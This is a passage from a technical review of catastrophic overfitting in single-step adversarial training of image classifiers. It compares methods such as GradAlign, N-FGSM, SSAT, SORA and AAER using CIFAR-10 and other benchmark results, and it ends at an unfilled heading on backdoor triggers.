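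They found one mechanism in a network with a single layer of four filters, which collapsed around epoch 6 at a budget of 10/255. One filter had turned into a Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine-grained noise. Its outputs on an unperturbed image were mostly negative, so the ReLU units behind it were off. Adding faint random noise switched nearly half of them on. Each unit that switches on adds a term to the pixel gradient, so the gradient at the noisy image pointed in a quite different direction. Setting this one filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The researchers could not find particular filters responsible in deep networks, so this mechanism may not explain what happens in a ResNet.

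#### The regulariser and its cost

GradAlign adds a penalty for low alignment to the FGSM training loss:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}, y) + \lambda\,\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

The weight λ controls the strength of the penalty. Andriushchenko and Flammarion set λ to 0.2 at a budget of 8/255 and to 2 at 16/255. GradAlign needs no multi-step search because η is random.

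GradAlign is slow because of the weight update. Its penalty is a function of pixel gradients, so lowering it requires knowing how those gradients change when the weights change, which is a mixed second derivative, ∇θ∇ₓL. Training code computes this by double backpropagation, which records the backward pass that produced each pixel gradient and then runs backward through that record. Training takes about three times as long as with FGSM alone. Since FGSM needs two gradient passes per minibatch, GradAlign takes about as long as six passes, or as long as PGD-5 training. It also needs more memory, and on ImageNet the researchers had to use smaller minibatches.

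The CIFAR-10 networks had these accuracies at the end of training, without early stopping:

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| PGD-2 | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| PGD-2 with GradAlign | 81.16% | 47.76% | 61.38% | 29.80% |
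| PGD-10 | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

At 8/255, GradAlign improved on FGSM-RS by 2.5 points, but PGD-2 was more robust than both and needs only three passes. GradAlign is much more useful at 16/255, where it was the only single-step method tested that worked without early stopping. Free-8's robust accuracy also fell to zero there. PGD-2 varied by 14 points between runs, so a second step doesn't reliably prevent catastrophic overfitting, but adding GradAlign made it stable. AutoAttack lowered the GradAlign network's robust accuracy to 44.54% at 8/255 and 20.56% at 16/255, so the PGD evaluation had considerably overestimated its robustness at the larger budget.

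Other penalties on the pixel gradient can also prevent the collapse. At 8/255, penalising the gradient's length gave 46.69% robust accuracy, and CURE, which penalises the change in the gradient between the clean image and the FGSM image, gave 47.25%. At 16/255 both did worse than GradAlign, with 13.64% and 25.38%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think GradAlign does better because it constrains only the gradient's direction. That several different penalties on curvature work is good evidence that curvature contributes to the collapse rather than just resulting from it. However, GradAlign without FGSM training gave little robustness, so near-linearity alone isn't enough.

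### Harmful perturbations inside the full step

Kim and colleagues looked at the loss along the line from the clean image to the FGSM image. A collapsed network could classify both ends of this line correctly but misclassify points between them. They call this decision boundary distortion. A longer perturbation normally does more harm, but here a perturbation of half the length could fool the network when the full one could not. PGD finds such points because it takes small steps through the inside of the perturbation budget.

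They measured distortion on the images that the network classifies correctly both clean and under FGSM. Distortion is the share of these images that the network misclassifies when the FGSM perturbation is multiplied by some k between 0 and 1. They tested 100 values of k per image. In the long FGSM-RS run, distortion appeared at epoch 22, just when robustness fell, and robustness recovered when distortion disappeared. PGD-2 and TRADES training never showed distortion. During the final collapse, the squared length of the pixel gradient also grew by a factor of about 35, which fits the sharp curvature that Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) also found distorted boundaries in an FGSM-trained network.

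Kim and colleagues concluded that the problem is the fixed length of the training perturbation, not its direction. Their claim about length is too strong, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion's PGD-10 networks stayed robust even though they were trained only at the corners of the budget, where perturbations are also full length. The timing doesn't show whether distortion causes the loss of robustness or the reverse, because the two appear together. Later work looked for an earlier cause. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022), Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues triggered the collapse by altering the training images. *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2024) describes a vicious circle between distorted boundaries and faulty training examples.

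#### Checking several step lengths

The remedy follows directly from the observation. Stable single-step adversarial training, or SSAT, computes one direction but tries several lengths along it:

1. Compute the FGSM-RS perturbation δ with one gradient pass from a random start.
2. Run the network forward on c checkpoints, x + δ/c, x + 2δ/c, and so on up to x + δ.
3. Train on the first checkpoint that the network gets wrong. If it gets them all right, train on x + δ. If it already got the randomly perturbed starting image wrong, train on the clean image.

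The checks need no backward passes. If forward and backward passes take equally long, SSAT with c = 3 takes as long as 3.5 gradient passes per minibatch, compared with two for FGSM-RS and three for PGD-2. In practice SSAT was faster than PGD-2, probably because forward passes are quicker and leave room for larger batches. Training for 200 epochs took 3.9 hours with SSAT, 3.2 with FGSM-RS and 4.5 with PGD-2.

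Early in training the network gets most images wrong, so SSAT uses little or no perturbation and increases it as the network improves. To test whether this gradual increase was enough to prevent collapse, Kim and colleagues trained FGSM-RS with SSAT's average perturbation size from each epoch, applied equally to all images. FGSM-RS still collapsed, so choosing the size separately for each image matters.

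They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a long stepwise schedule and a short cyclic one, and tested them with 50-step PGD and 10 restarts:

| Training | Clean, 200 epochs | Robust, 200 epochs | Clean, 30 epochs | Robust, 30 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 84.5% | 0.1% | 84.3% | 45.5% |
| GradAlign | 83.9% | 31.7% | 82.1% | 46.9% |
| SSAT, c = 3 | 87.7% | 33.9% | 89.1% | 37.8% |
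| PGD-2 | 86.6% | 36.0% | 85.5% | 45.0% |
| PGD-7 | 84.4% | 40.5% | 81.5% | 49.2% |

In the long runs, SSAT was the most robust single-step method, with 32.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. In the short runs, FGSM-RS didn't collapse and was 7.7 points more robust than SSAT. SSAT picks the shortest harmful perturbation it finds rather than the most harmful, so it trains on weaker examples, which would explain both its high clean accuracy and its lower robustness. Kim and colleagues noted that its average perturbation never grew to the full budget under the cyclic schedule. The short FGSM-RS run was more robust than any of the 200-epoch networks, including PGD-7, so someone free to choose the schedule would gain little from SSAT at this perturbation budget.

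Tiny ImageNet was harder for every method. FGSM-RS collapsed after epoch 49, while SSAT kept 7.8% robust accuracy and PGD-2 kept 10.3%. Kim and colleagues also found that GradAlign collapsed at epoch 67 with λ = 0.2, the value recommended for CIFAR-10. By epoch 89 its distortion had returned to zero, but its accuracy under PGD was still almost zero, so a network can lose its distorted boundaries without regaining robustness. Raising λ to 2 prevented the collapse, but gave lower robust accuracy on the training images than SSAT or PGD-2.

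## Single-step methods designed to stay robust (2020–2026)

GradAlign kept FGSM training robust at a budget of 16/255, but it made training take three times as long. Most later single-step methods try to avoid catastrophic overfitting with little more computation than the two gradient passes of FGSM-RS. They do this by changing the noise, the step size, the starting point, the training loss or the form of the step. Most of them work at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with a small network, but FGSM-RS often does too. The differences between methods are much clearer with larger budgets, wider networks and less familiar datasets.

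### Noise and step size

FGSM-RS treats its random start as part of the attack, so it clips the sum of noise and step back into the budget. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, instead treated the noise as data augmentation, like a random crop, and attacked the noisy image. Their method, N-FGSM, goes through three steps for each minibatch:

1. Draw every entry of the noise η at random between −k and k, with k = 2ε by default.
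2. Run one gradient pass on x + η and add a full step: x′ = x + η + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)).
3. Update the weights on x′, without clipping the perturbation to the budget.

This method takes two gradient passes and stores nothing. With a test budget of 8/255, the noise can change a pixel by up to 16/255 and the step by another 8/255, so training images can differ from the originals by up to three times that budget.

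Clipping can cancel the effect of the gradient step when the noise is strong. If a pixel's noise is +2ε, the step moves it to 3ε or ε, depending on the gradient, but clipping then puts it at ε in both cases. de Jorge and colleagues found that clipping reduced how far the step moved the final perturbation from pure noise. It also lowered robust accuracy, and the drop grew with the strength of the noise. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), removing the clipping from FGSM-RS had already raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 43.57% to 47.56% and extended the usable budgets to 11/255. N-FGSM needed stronger noise as well as no clipping to avoid collapse in all settings.

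N-FGSM's robustness is hard to reconcile with the idea that a random start helps by making perturbations shorter. If the noise and the gradient's signs are unrelated, the average squared change to a pixel is 4ε²/3 from the noise plus ε² from the step. This makes the perturbation about 1.53 times as long as plain FGSM's, compared with about 0.89 times for FGSM-RS. Yet N-FGSM stays robust in settings where FGSM-RS collapses. de Jorge and colleagues found that N-FGSM made the loss around training images as smooth as GradAlign did, and suggest that strong noise has the same effect as an explicit penalty on curvature.

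They trained a PreActResNet-18 and the wider WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, at budgets up to 16/255 on the CIFAR datasets. They attacked the models with 50-step PGD with 10 restarts and averaged each result over three runs. N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign in about a third of the training time, but it loses some clean accuracy. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) measured clean accuracy of 79.05% for N-FGSM and 82.61% for FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Under AutoAttack, N-FGSM reached 43.95%, 2.2 points less than PGD-10 training on the same schedule.

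#### Ignoring small gradients

FGSM moves every pixel equally far, even when its gradient is almost zero. Moving such a pixel should raise the loss only slightly, so a little downward curvature can make the step lower the loss instead. ZeroGrad, which Golgooni and colleagues proposed in 2021, leaves these pixels out of the step. A setting q controls how many gradient entries it sets to zero, and the remaining pixels move by 2ε from a random start. ZeroGrad also needs only two passes and no extra storage.

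The best q depends on the dataset, the network and the perturbation budget. When de Jorge and colleagues tuned q for each budget and dataset, ZeroGrad consistently avoided collapse but was less robust than N-FGSM, especially at large budgets. Using one recommended q for CIFAR-10, Teymourian and colleagues got 43.05% accuracy under AutoAttack with a PreActResNet-18 and 0.00% with a WRN-28-10.

Instead of using q, MultiGrad, a variant by the same researchers, computes the gradient at several random points around each image and changes only the pixels for which all the gradients have the same sign. With the usual three points, it runs one pass on a minibatch three times as large, which takes as much computation as three ordinary passes. Including the weight update, training takes the equivalent of four passes per minibatch, one more than PGD-2.

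#### A separate step for each image

ATAS, by Huang and colleagues, takes small steps for images with long pixel gradients, which tend to be the ones where FGSM overshoots. For image i, it keeps a running average of the squared gradient length and divides by its root:

$$v_i \leftarrow \beta v_i + (1-\beta)\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\gamma}{c+\sqrt{v_i}}$$

On the CIFAR datasets, ATAS uses β = 0.5, c = 0.01 and γ = 2cε, so the step is close to 2ε for an image with a negligible gradient and falls to ε when √v reaches 0.01. ATAS takes two passes, but it starts from ATTA's stored perturbations, so its memory use grows with the dataset. Teymourian and colleagues could not run it on Tiny ImageNet with their RTX 4090 card. On CIFAR-10, it reached 87.25% accuracy on clean images but only 37.25% under AutoAttack, 8.9 points below PGD-10 training. Its short steps bring a trade-off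 between clean accuracy and robustness similar to SSAT's.

In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that images for which the network has low confidence in the correct class contribute most to both catastrophic overfitting and the loss of clean accuracy. Their method scales each image's perturbation according to this confidence instead of the gradient length. It also adjusts the training target according to the network's current prediction, so that training puts less emphasis on wrong signals. A penalty steadies the gradients while these settings change.

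### Starting from earlier perturbations

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked the share of perturbed training examples that the network misclassified. This share dropped sharply at epoch 20 for plain FGSM and at epoch 74 for FGSM-RS, and robustness to PGD dropped at the same time. PGD-2 training still produced successful perturbations after 110 epochs. Its second step is FGSM from a start that is already harmful. Computing such a start takes a gradient pass, so Jia and colleagues avoid it by reusing perturbations from earlier in training.

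Their method, FGSM-PGI, has three versions. FGSM-BP starts from the previous minibatch's perturbations, as free training does. FGSM-EP starts from the same image's perturbation in the previous epoch, which is ATTA's one-step update. FGSM-MEP uses a longer history. For each image it stores a start η and a running sum g of gradient signs, and in each epoch it does the following:

1. Compute s = sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)) with one gradient pass.
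2. Train on the perturbation δ = clip(η + α·s).
3. Update the history, g ← μg + s, where μ controls how quickly old signs fade.
4. Prepare the next epoch's start, η ← clip(η + α·sign(g)).

A single unusual gradient therefore affects the current training perturbation but often leaves the direction of the stored start unchanged. All three versions also add a penalty, λ‖f(x + δ) − f(x + η)‖², where f is the network's output, to discourage different outputs at the start and end of the step.

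The penalty adds some computation because the weight gradient depends on two copies of each image. If the code keeps the forward pass from step 1, the added computation is one backward pass per minibatch. Memory is a larger obstacle, since FGSM-MEP stores two numbers for every pixel value in the dataset, twice as many as ATTA.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the final networks reached these accuracies at 8/255:

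| Version | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-BP | 83.09% | 53.33% | 47.17% |
| FGSM-EP | 81.27% | 53.63% | 46.83% |
| FGSM-MEP | 81.72% | 54.17% | 49.00% |

Each version trained for 73 minutes, and FGSM-MEP's last epoch was its best, so it showed no sign of collapse or late decline. FGSM-BP came within two points of it under AutoAttack while storing perturbations for only one minibatch, so most of the robustness doesn't depend on storing past perturbations for each image. Wong and colleagues had reached only 42.37% under a similar attack when they started from the previous minibatch's perturbation. The penalty and the rest of the training set-up therefore probably account for much of the improvement.

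Pan, Li and Yao found in 2024 that a stored perturbation has to work on many versions of an image, much like a universal perturbation, because random cropping and mirroring change the image from epoch to epoch. They instead started FGSM from universal perturbations shared by the whole dataset, by a class or by a group of images with similar features. Storing one perturbation per CIFAR-10 class takes about 0.12 megabytes, compared with 600 megabytes for one per image.

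FGSM-PCO, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, also uses old perturbations, but blends the resulting images with newly attacked ones in proportions that depend on how well each kind currently fools the network. If the new examples stop fooling it, the old ones can keep training useful. The method is also meant to help a collapsed network recover.

### Changing the loss

A network that collapses produces very different outputs for nearby images, so penalising these differences might prevent the collapse. Guided adversarial training (GAT), which Sriramanan and colleagues introduced in 2020, penalises the squared Euclidean distance between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed images. The penalty is also part of the loss that the attack tries to raise, which gives the single step a better direction.

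In 2021, they replaced this distance with the nuclear norm and named the method NuAT. Put the network's outputs for a minibatch X into a matrix f(X) with one row per image and one column per class. NuAT then minimises

$$L(f(X), y) + \lambda\,\|f(X+\delta)-f(X)\|_*, \qquad \|A\|_* = \sum_i \sigma_i(A)$$

where the σᵢ are the singular values of A, the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its main directions. Suppose the perturbations shift the outputs of every image in the same direction. The difference matrix then has only one nonzero singular value, and the nuclear norm equals the square root of the sum of all its squared entries. If the same total change is spread evenly over r independent directions, the nuclear norm is √r times as large. Unlike GAT's penalty, it therefore depends on how the changes across the minibatch relate to one another.

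NuAT needs four forward and two backward passes per minibatch, which take about as long as three gradient passes if forward and backward passes take equal time. It also uses roughly three times the memory of FGSM-RS. Its penalty can make single-step training very effective, but it was not reliable in the settings tested by Teymourian and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, a PreActResNet-18 trained with NuAT reached 45.90% under AutoAttack, almost as much as with PGD-10 training. But an ordinary ResNet-18, which differs mainly in the order of operations inside its blocks, averaged 18.60% with a standard deviation of 19 points, and a WRN-28-10 averaged 7.13%.

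#### Linearity without double backpropagation

ELLE, which Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024, pursues the same goal as GradAlign but compares losses instead of gradients. It picks two random points a and b inside the budget around an image, and a third point on the line between them, c = (1 − t)a + tb, with t random between 0 and 1. If the loss is linear, its value at c is the corresponding average of its values at a and b. ELLE penalises the squared difference:

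$$\Big|\,L(c) - (1-t)\,L(a) - t\,L(b)\,\Big|^2$$

This expression contains no pixel gradient, so ELLE avoids double backpropagation, but the three extra points still take time and memory. Teymourian and colleagues found that ELLE took about twice as long as their two-pass method and used three times as much memory. ELLE needs less computation than GradAlign but is slower than PGD-2.

ELLE is also designed for large budgets and long training schedules, but its penalty is difficult to scale. With a weight of 1,000, Teymourian and colleagues got 40.63% accuracy under AutoAttack from a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, less than with FGSM-RS. On wide networks the penalty could reach about 10²⁰, causing numerical overflow that ruined training runs.

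#### Other additions to the loss

ConvergeSmooth (2023) limits how much the training loss changes from one epoch to the next, because abrupt changes in the loss accompany the collapse in robustness. LIET (2025) tries to remove the information about the correct label that a single-step perturbation can carry. It uses selected images to capture the label information that transfers between images, and softens the training labels unevenly across classes.

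De Palma and colleagues (2024) combined the loss under a single-step attack with the upper bound used in certified training, which covers the loss over every perturbation in the budget. Training on the bound alone produces networks whose robustness can be proved, but usually makes them much less accurate. With suitable tuning, the combined loss prevented catastrophic overfitting and in some settings matched the robustness of multi-step training. De Palma and colleagues also proposed a simpler penalty that has a similar effect and runs much faster.

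### Changing the form of the step

FGSM's sign function discards the size of the gradient. A small change in the weights also usually leaves every sign the same, so the derivative of the perturbation with respect to the weights is zero almost everywhere. Fast-BAT, introduced by Yihua Zhang and colleagues in 2021, treats training as a bi-level problem, in which the solution of the inner search is a function of the weights. Its inner step does not use the sign function, and its weight update accounts for how the perturbation changes with the weights. They report better robustness than FGSM-RS without an explicit penalty on the network.

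#### Adapting the norm

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, keep part of the information about size by changing the norm that limits the training perturbation. The ℓp norm of a list is (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), which becomes the largest absolute value as p grows without limit. For a pixel gradient g, their single step, ℓp-FGSM, is

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g)\left|\frac{g}{\|g\|_q}\right|^{q-1}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

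with the power taken entry by entry. At p = 2, the step follows the gradient itself. As p grows, q − 1 approaches zero and the formula turns into FGSM. In between, pixels with small gradients move less than others, so ℓp-FGSM works like a gradual version of ZeroGrad.

Mehouachi and Jabari trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs at 8/255. Low values of p avoided collapse but gave less robustness against ℓ∞ attacks. Values of 32 and above were more robust at first, but could still collapse. The method therefore chooses p from the participation ratio, which estimates how many pixels contribute meaningfully to the gradient:

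$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2, \qquad \cos\angle(g,\operatorname{sign} g) = \sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_1/d}$$

Here d is the number of pixel values. The ratio is 1 when only one gradient entry is nonzero and d when all entries are equally large. If it equals d/4, the sign step points 60 degrees away from the gradient. When the gradient is concentrated like this, the method lowers p to keep the step closer to it. For this example on CIFAR-10, the paper's approximation d^(1/2 − 1/p) ≈ √PR₁ gives p of about 12, although the final rule also uses a measure of entropy.

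In the NeurIPS 2025 version of *Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Mehouachi and Jabari support their explanation by observing that ℓ2 training rarely collapses at small budgets. But their main illustration compares an ℓ2 budget of 32/255 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, a full ℓ∞ step of that size has a Euclidean length of about 443/255, nearly 14 times the ℓ2 budget. Plain FGSM doesn't collapse at very small budgets either, so the difference may be due more to step length than to the norm. Lowering p also shortens the step, which at p = 32 is at most 0.78 times as long as FGSM's.

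The method takes 1.02 times as long as FGSM training, and Mehouachi and Jabari report no collapse at 8/255. Combined with a random start and a consistency penalty, it reached 49.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. That result doesn't show what the adaptive norm achieves alone.

#### Estimating curvature from the second pass

SORA, short for "second-order adaptive", keeps the sign function and adapts the length of the step. Teymourian and colleagues begin with a quadratic approximation of the loss along the FGSM direction p = sign(g):

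$$L(x+\alpha p) \approx L(x) + \alpha\|g\|_1 + \tfrac{\alpha^2}{2}\,p^{\top}Hp$$

If the loss curves downwards, it peaks at α* = −‖g‖₁/(pᵀHp). The matrix H of second derivatives is far too large to compute, but the gradient g′ at the end of a step contains the part that matters, since g′ ≈ g + αHp. Substituting this gives

$$\alpha^{*} = \frac{\alpha}{1 - p\cdot g'/\|g\|_1}$$

As in free training, the backward pass of the weight update also yields g′ at almost no cost. SORA then trains as follows:

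1. Start from random noise between −ε and ε and compute g with one gradient pass.
2. Give each pixel value its own random step length between 0 and α*, and move it in the direction p without clipping to the budget.
3. Run a second pass to update the weights, and keep g′.
4. Update a running average v of p·g′/‖g‖₁, and set α* = min(2ε, 0.02/(1 − v)) for the next minibatch, or 2ε if v is 1 or more.

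The formula uses a fixed value of 0.02 in place of α to keep it stable. At ε = 8/255, the cap of 2ε applies until v drops below about 0.68, which means the slope along the step has fallen by roughly a third. The curvature estimate always comes from earlier minibatches and weights. Teymourian and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because the collapse affects all images at once. SORA needs two passes, and its storage does not grow with the dataset.

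They tested several networks on six datasets, mostly with three runs each, including two collections of medical images. PathMNIST contains colon tissue, and TissueMNIST contains kidney cells. These are accuracies under AutoAttack, at 3/255 for TissueMNIST and 8/255 for the others:

| Dataset and network | N-FGSM | SORA | PGD-2 | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 43.95% | 43.83% | 42.30% | 46.15% |
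| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 45.26% | 44.96% | 42.69% | 47.17% |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 21.75% | 21.56% | 20.72% | 22.88% |
| PathMNIST, PreActResNet-18 | 1.90% | 35.54% | 40.84% | 50.70% |
| TissueMNIST, PreActResNet-18 | 48.15% | 47.06% | 46.75% | 48.56% |

On the CIFAR datasets, SORA and N-FGSM perform almost equally, one to two and a half points behind PGD-10 training. SORA's step length stayed at the cap for almost all of CIFAR-10 training, so its second-order estimate had little effect there. The method was essentially FGSM with a random start and random step lengths.

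The estimate matters on PathMNIST, where removing it lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%. Replacing the random step lengths with fixed ones lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, although Teymourian and colleagues emphasise the variety of the perturbations. N-FGSM reached 37.08% under PGD-10 with half the usual step, but the same setting lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 48.73% to 39.84%.

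SORA's large lead on PathMNIST should be treated with some caution, because Teymourian and colleagues used this dataset to choose two of the method's settings. On TissueMNIST, where they did no tuning, N-FGSM was 1.1 points ahead. SORA led by 3.0 points on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, in a single run without tuning. But on Tiny ImageNet with a WRN-28-10 it was 2.3 points less robust than N-FGSM, so the claim that it matches or beats the other fast methods in every setting is too strong. PGD-2, which needs one more pass per minibatch, also beat SORA by 5.3 points on PathMNIST.

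### Evidence at budgets above 8/255

Teymourian and colleagues trained four of these methods at larger budgets on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under PGD-10 with the training budget:

| Training | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | Clean, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 61.53% | 41.91% | 12.08% | 8.86% | 83.89% |
| MultiGrad | 66.49% | 48.22% | 36.65% | 0.00% | 74.87% |
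| N-FGSM | 66.44% | 48.73% | 37.54% | 29.23% | 61.20% |
| SORA | 66.86% | 48.64% | 37.32% | 27.12% | 67.66% |

The paper's table of budgets lists MultiGrad's AutoAttack result at 8/255 as 43.33%. The figure above is for PGD-10.

Only N-FGSM and SORA remained robust up to 16/255. At that budget, SORA was 2.1 points less robust than N-FGSM but 6.5 points more accurate on clean images. MultiGrad lost all its robustness between 12/255 and 16/255. ATAS varied by more than six points between runs at each of the two larger budgets, probably because some runs collapsed.

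The evidence for N-FGSM is the strongest, because two research groups found it stable at large budgets. ZeroGrad avoided collapse at these budgets with a separately tuned q, and the ELLE paper also reports stability there. The results above for FGSM-PGI, NuAT and ℓp-FGSM are all at 8/255, so they don't show whether these methods would stay stable at 16/255.

The experiment at 16/255 did not include multi-step training or an AutoAttack test. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had trained the same kind of network with PGD-10 and measured 33.24% robust accuracy under a stronger attack, which suggests that N-FGSM trails multi-step training by at least four points and SORA by at least six. In their tests at this budget, GradAlign's accuracy was about eight points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, and the figures for N-FGSM and SORA could fall by a similar amount.

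## Later explanations of the collapse (2022–2026)

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation left open why the loss of a deep network starts to curve sharply during training. Later researchers looked for the cause in the training images, faulty training examples, particular layers, and the path the weights take.

### Features in the data

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues argued in 2022 that the collapse occurs when the network takes a shortcut. Some image features are easier to learn than robust ones, but an attacker can erase them within the perturbation budget. Adversarial training makes the network use both kinds, and if the training attack stops working, the network can go back to relying on the easier ones.

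Nobody can list the easy and robust features of real photographs, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added a feature of their own. They changed each image x of class y to

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y)$$

where v(y) is a fixed pattern for the class, with every entry +1 or −1, and β is its strength. They chose coarse patterns, which overlap strongly with the content of natural images.

They then trained a PreActResNet-18 on the modified CIFAR-10 images with plain FGSM. Training on the original images does not collapse at perturbation budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, but adding patterns about as strong as the budget reduced robust accuracy to zero. Weak patterns changed little, and strong ones made the network very robust because the attack could not erase them. The researchers also induced the collapse on four other datasets, with a wider network, and with random patterns.

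Tests on the modified images, the original images, and images with the patterns swapped between classes showed which features each network used. With β at 8/255 and a budget of 6/255, the PGD-trained network used both the image and the pattern, while the ordinarily trained network used only the pattern. The FGSM-trained network behaved like the PGD-trained one until it collapsed around epoch 8, then relied on the pattern alone.

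The curvature of the loss rose steeply in both PGD and FGSM training before the collapse. It then levelled off under PGD but shot up under FGSM, ending about 100 times higher. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues think a network has to become more nonlinear to combine the two kinds of features, which eventually makes FGSM's straight-line approximation fail.

Their control experiment supports this. Before adding the patterns, they removed everything in the images that overlapped with them, so that a strong enough pattern was sufficient by itself for robust classification. Curvature stayed low, and none of the tested combinations of β and budget caused a collapse. This is good causal evidence for the modified datasets, but it doesn't identify the responsible features in ordinary CIFAR-10. Removing fine detail from the original images let plain FGSM keep 47.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 instead of 0.0%,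 but the same filter failed at 16/255. The account also doesn't explain why some random seeds collapse and others don't when the images are the same.

On ImageNet-100, the induced collapse was also harder to detect. PGD could no longer find harmful perturbations, but AutoAttack could, so a network can pass a PGD test after it has collapsed.

*Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) adds terms to the training loss that control how much the network's internal activations differ between clean and attacked images. These terms can prevent or induce the collapse. This links the activations to the collapse, but changing them also changes the network's outputs around each image, so the experiment doesn't show which change comes first.

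### Training examples whose loss falls

In *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, Runqi Lin, Chaojian Yu and Tongliang Liu looked at individual training examples. An FGSM step is supposed to raise the loss. They call an example abnormal if the step lowers it:

$$L(\theta, x+\eta+\delta, y) < L(\theta, x+\eta, y)$$

Here η is the random start and δ is the step. In the quadratic approximation behind SORA, an example is abnormal when the step is more than twice the distance to the peak of the loss. The number of abnormal examples is therefore another measure of curvature.

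In an FGSM-RS run at 16/255, a few abnormal examples appeared before the collapse. Their number grew 19-fold at epoch 9, when robustness collapsed, and by epoch 10 it was about 66 times the earlier level. Robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero within 18 weight updates. Lin, Yu and Liu concluded that training on abnormal examples makes the loss surface more curved, which creates more of them.

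Leaving the abnormal examples out of training delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, so these examples speed it up but are not its only cause. PGD training also produces some abnormal examples and does not collapse. The account also doesn't explain what creates the first abnormal examples.

#### The AAER penalty

Their remedy, AAER, adds a penalty to the training loss. If n of the m images in a minibatch are abnormal, the penalty is

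$$\lambda_1\frac{n}{m}\Big[\lambda_2\, C + \lambda_3 \max(D_{\text{abnormal}} - D_{\text{normal}},\, 0)\Big]$$

C is the average fall in loss over the abnormal examples. Each D is the average squared change in the network's outputs for one group of examples during the step. The count n has no useful gradient, so it only sets the strength of the other terms. This explains why penalising the count alone left robust accuracy at zero. The D terms were essential, since every version without them collapsed at 16/255.

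AAER adds 1.8% to the training time of FGSM-RS. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for a PreActResNet-18, averaged over three runs. The first three columns show accuracy under PGD-50 with 10 restarts.

| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 46.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-RS with AAER | 46.14% | 23.87% | 10.62% | 17.03% |
| N-FGSM | 47.91% | 27.14% | 8.30% | 19.06% |
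| N-FGSM with AAER | 48.31% | 28.20% | 12.97% | 20.18% |
| PGD-2 | 45.27% | 24.32% | 11.24% | 18.52% |
| PGD-10 (PGD-20 at 32/255) | 50.67% | 29.34% | 16.10% | 22.29% |

The AAER penalty helps most when the underlying method collapses. At 16/255, it adds only about one point to N-FGSM, which is already stable. In the same experiments, FGSM-PGI, which did well at 8/255, falls to 4.16% at 16/255.

The AAER penalty needs careful tuning. Lin, Yu and Liu chose different weights for each dataset, network and perturbation budget, and at 16/255 lowering λ₃ from 3.25 to 2.25 made the collapse return. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) lists FastAT Benchmark results in which N-FGSM with AAER averaged 8.74% on Tiny-ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 11.65 points, so some of those runs had probably collapsed.

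### Shortcuts in particular layers

Lin, Yu and three co-authors examined a network's layers separately in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024). Throughout single-step training, they added random changes to the weights of layer 1, 5, 9, 13 or 17 and measured how much the loss changed. The earlier layers became more distorted than the later ones during the collapse.

The paper that introduced Layer-Aware Adversarial Weight Perturbation (LAP) attributes the collapse to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which let the network resist the training attack without learning features that withstand other attacks. LAP disrupts these shortcuts by changing the weights during training, with a strength that adapts to each layer. Lin's thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, attributes ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting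 all to excessive memorisation of particular training patterns.

The layer test shows where the network is fragile, but not where the collapse began. Every later layer depends on the output of the early ones, so a change that involves the whole network could be easiest to detect in the early weights.

### Shared features and backdoor triggers

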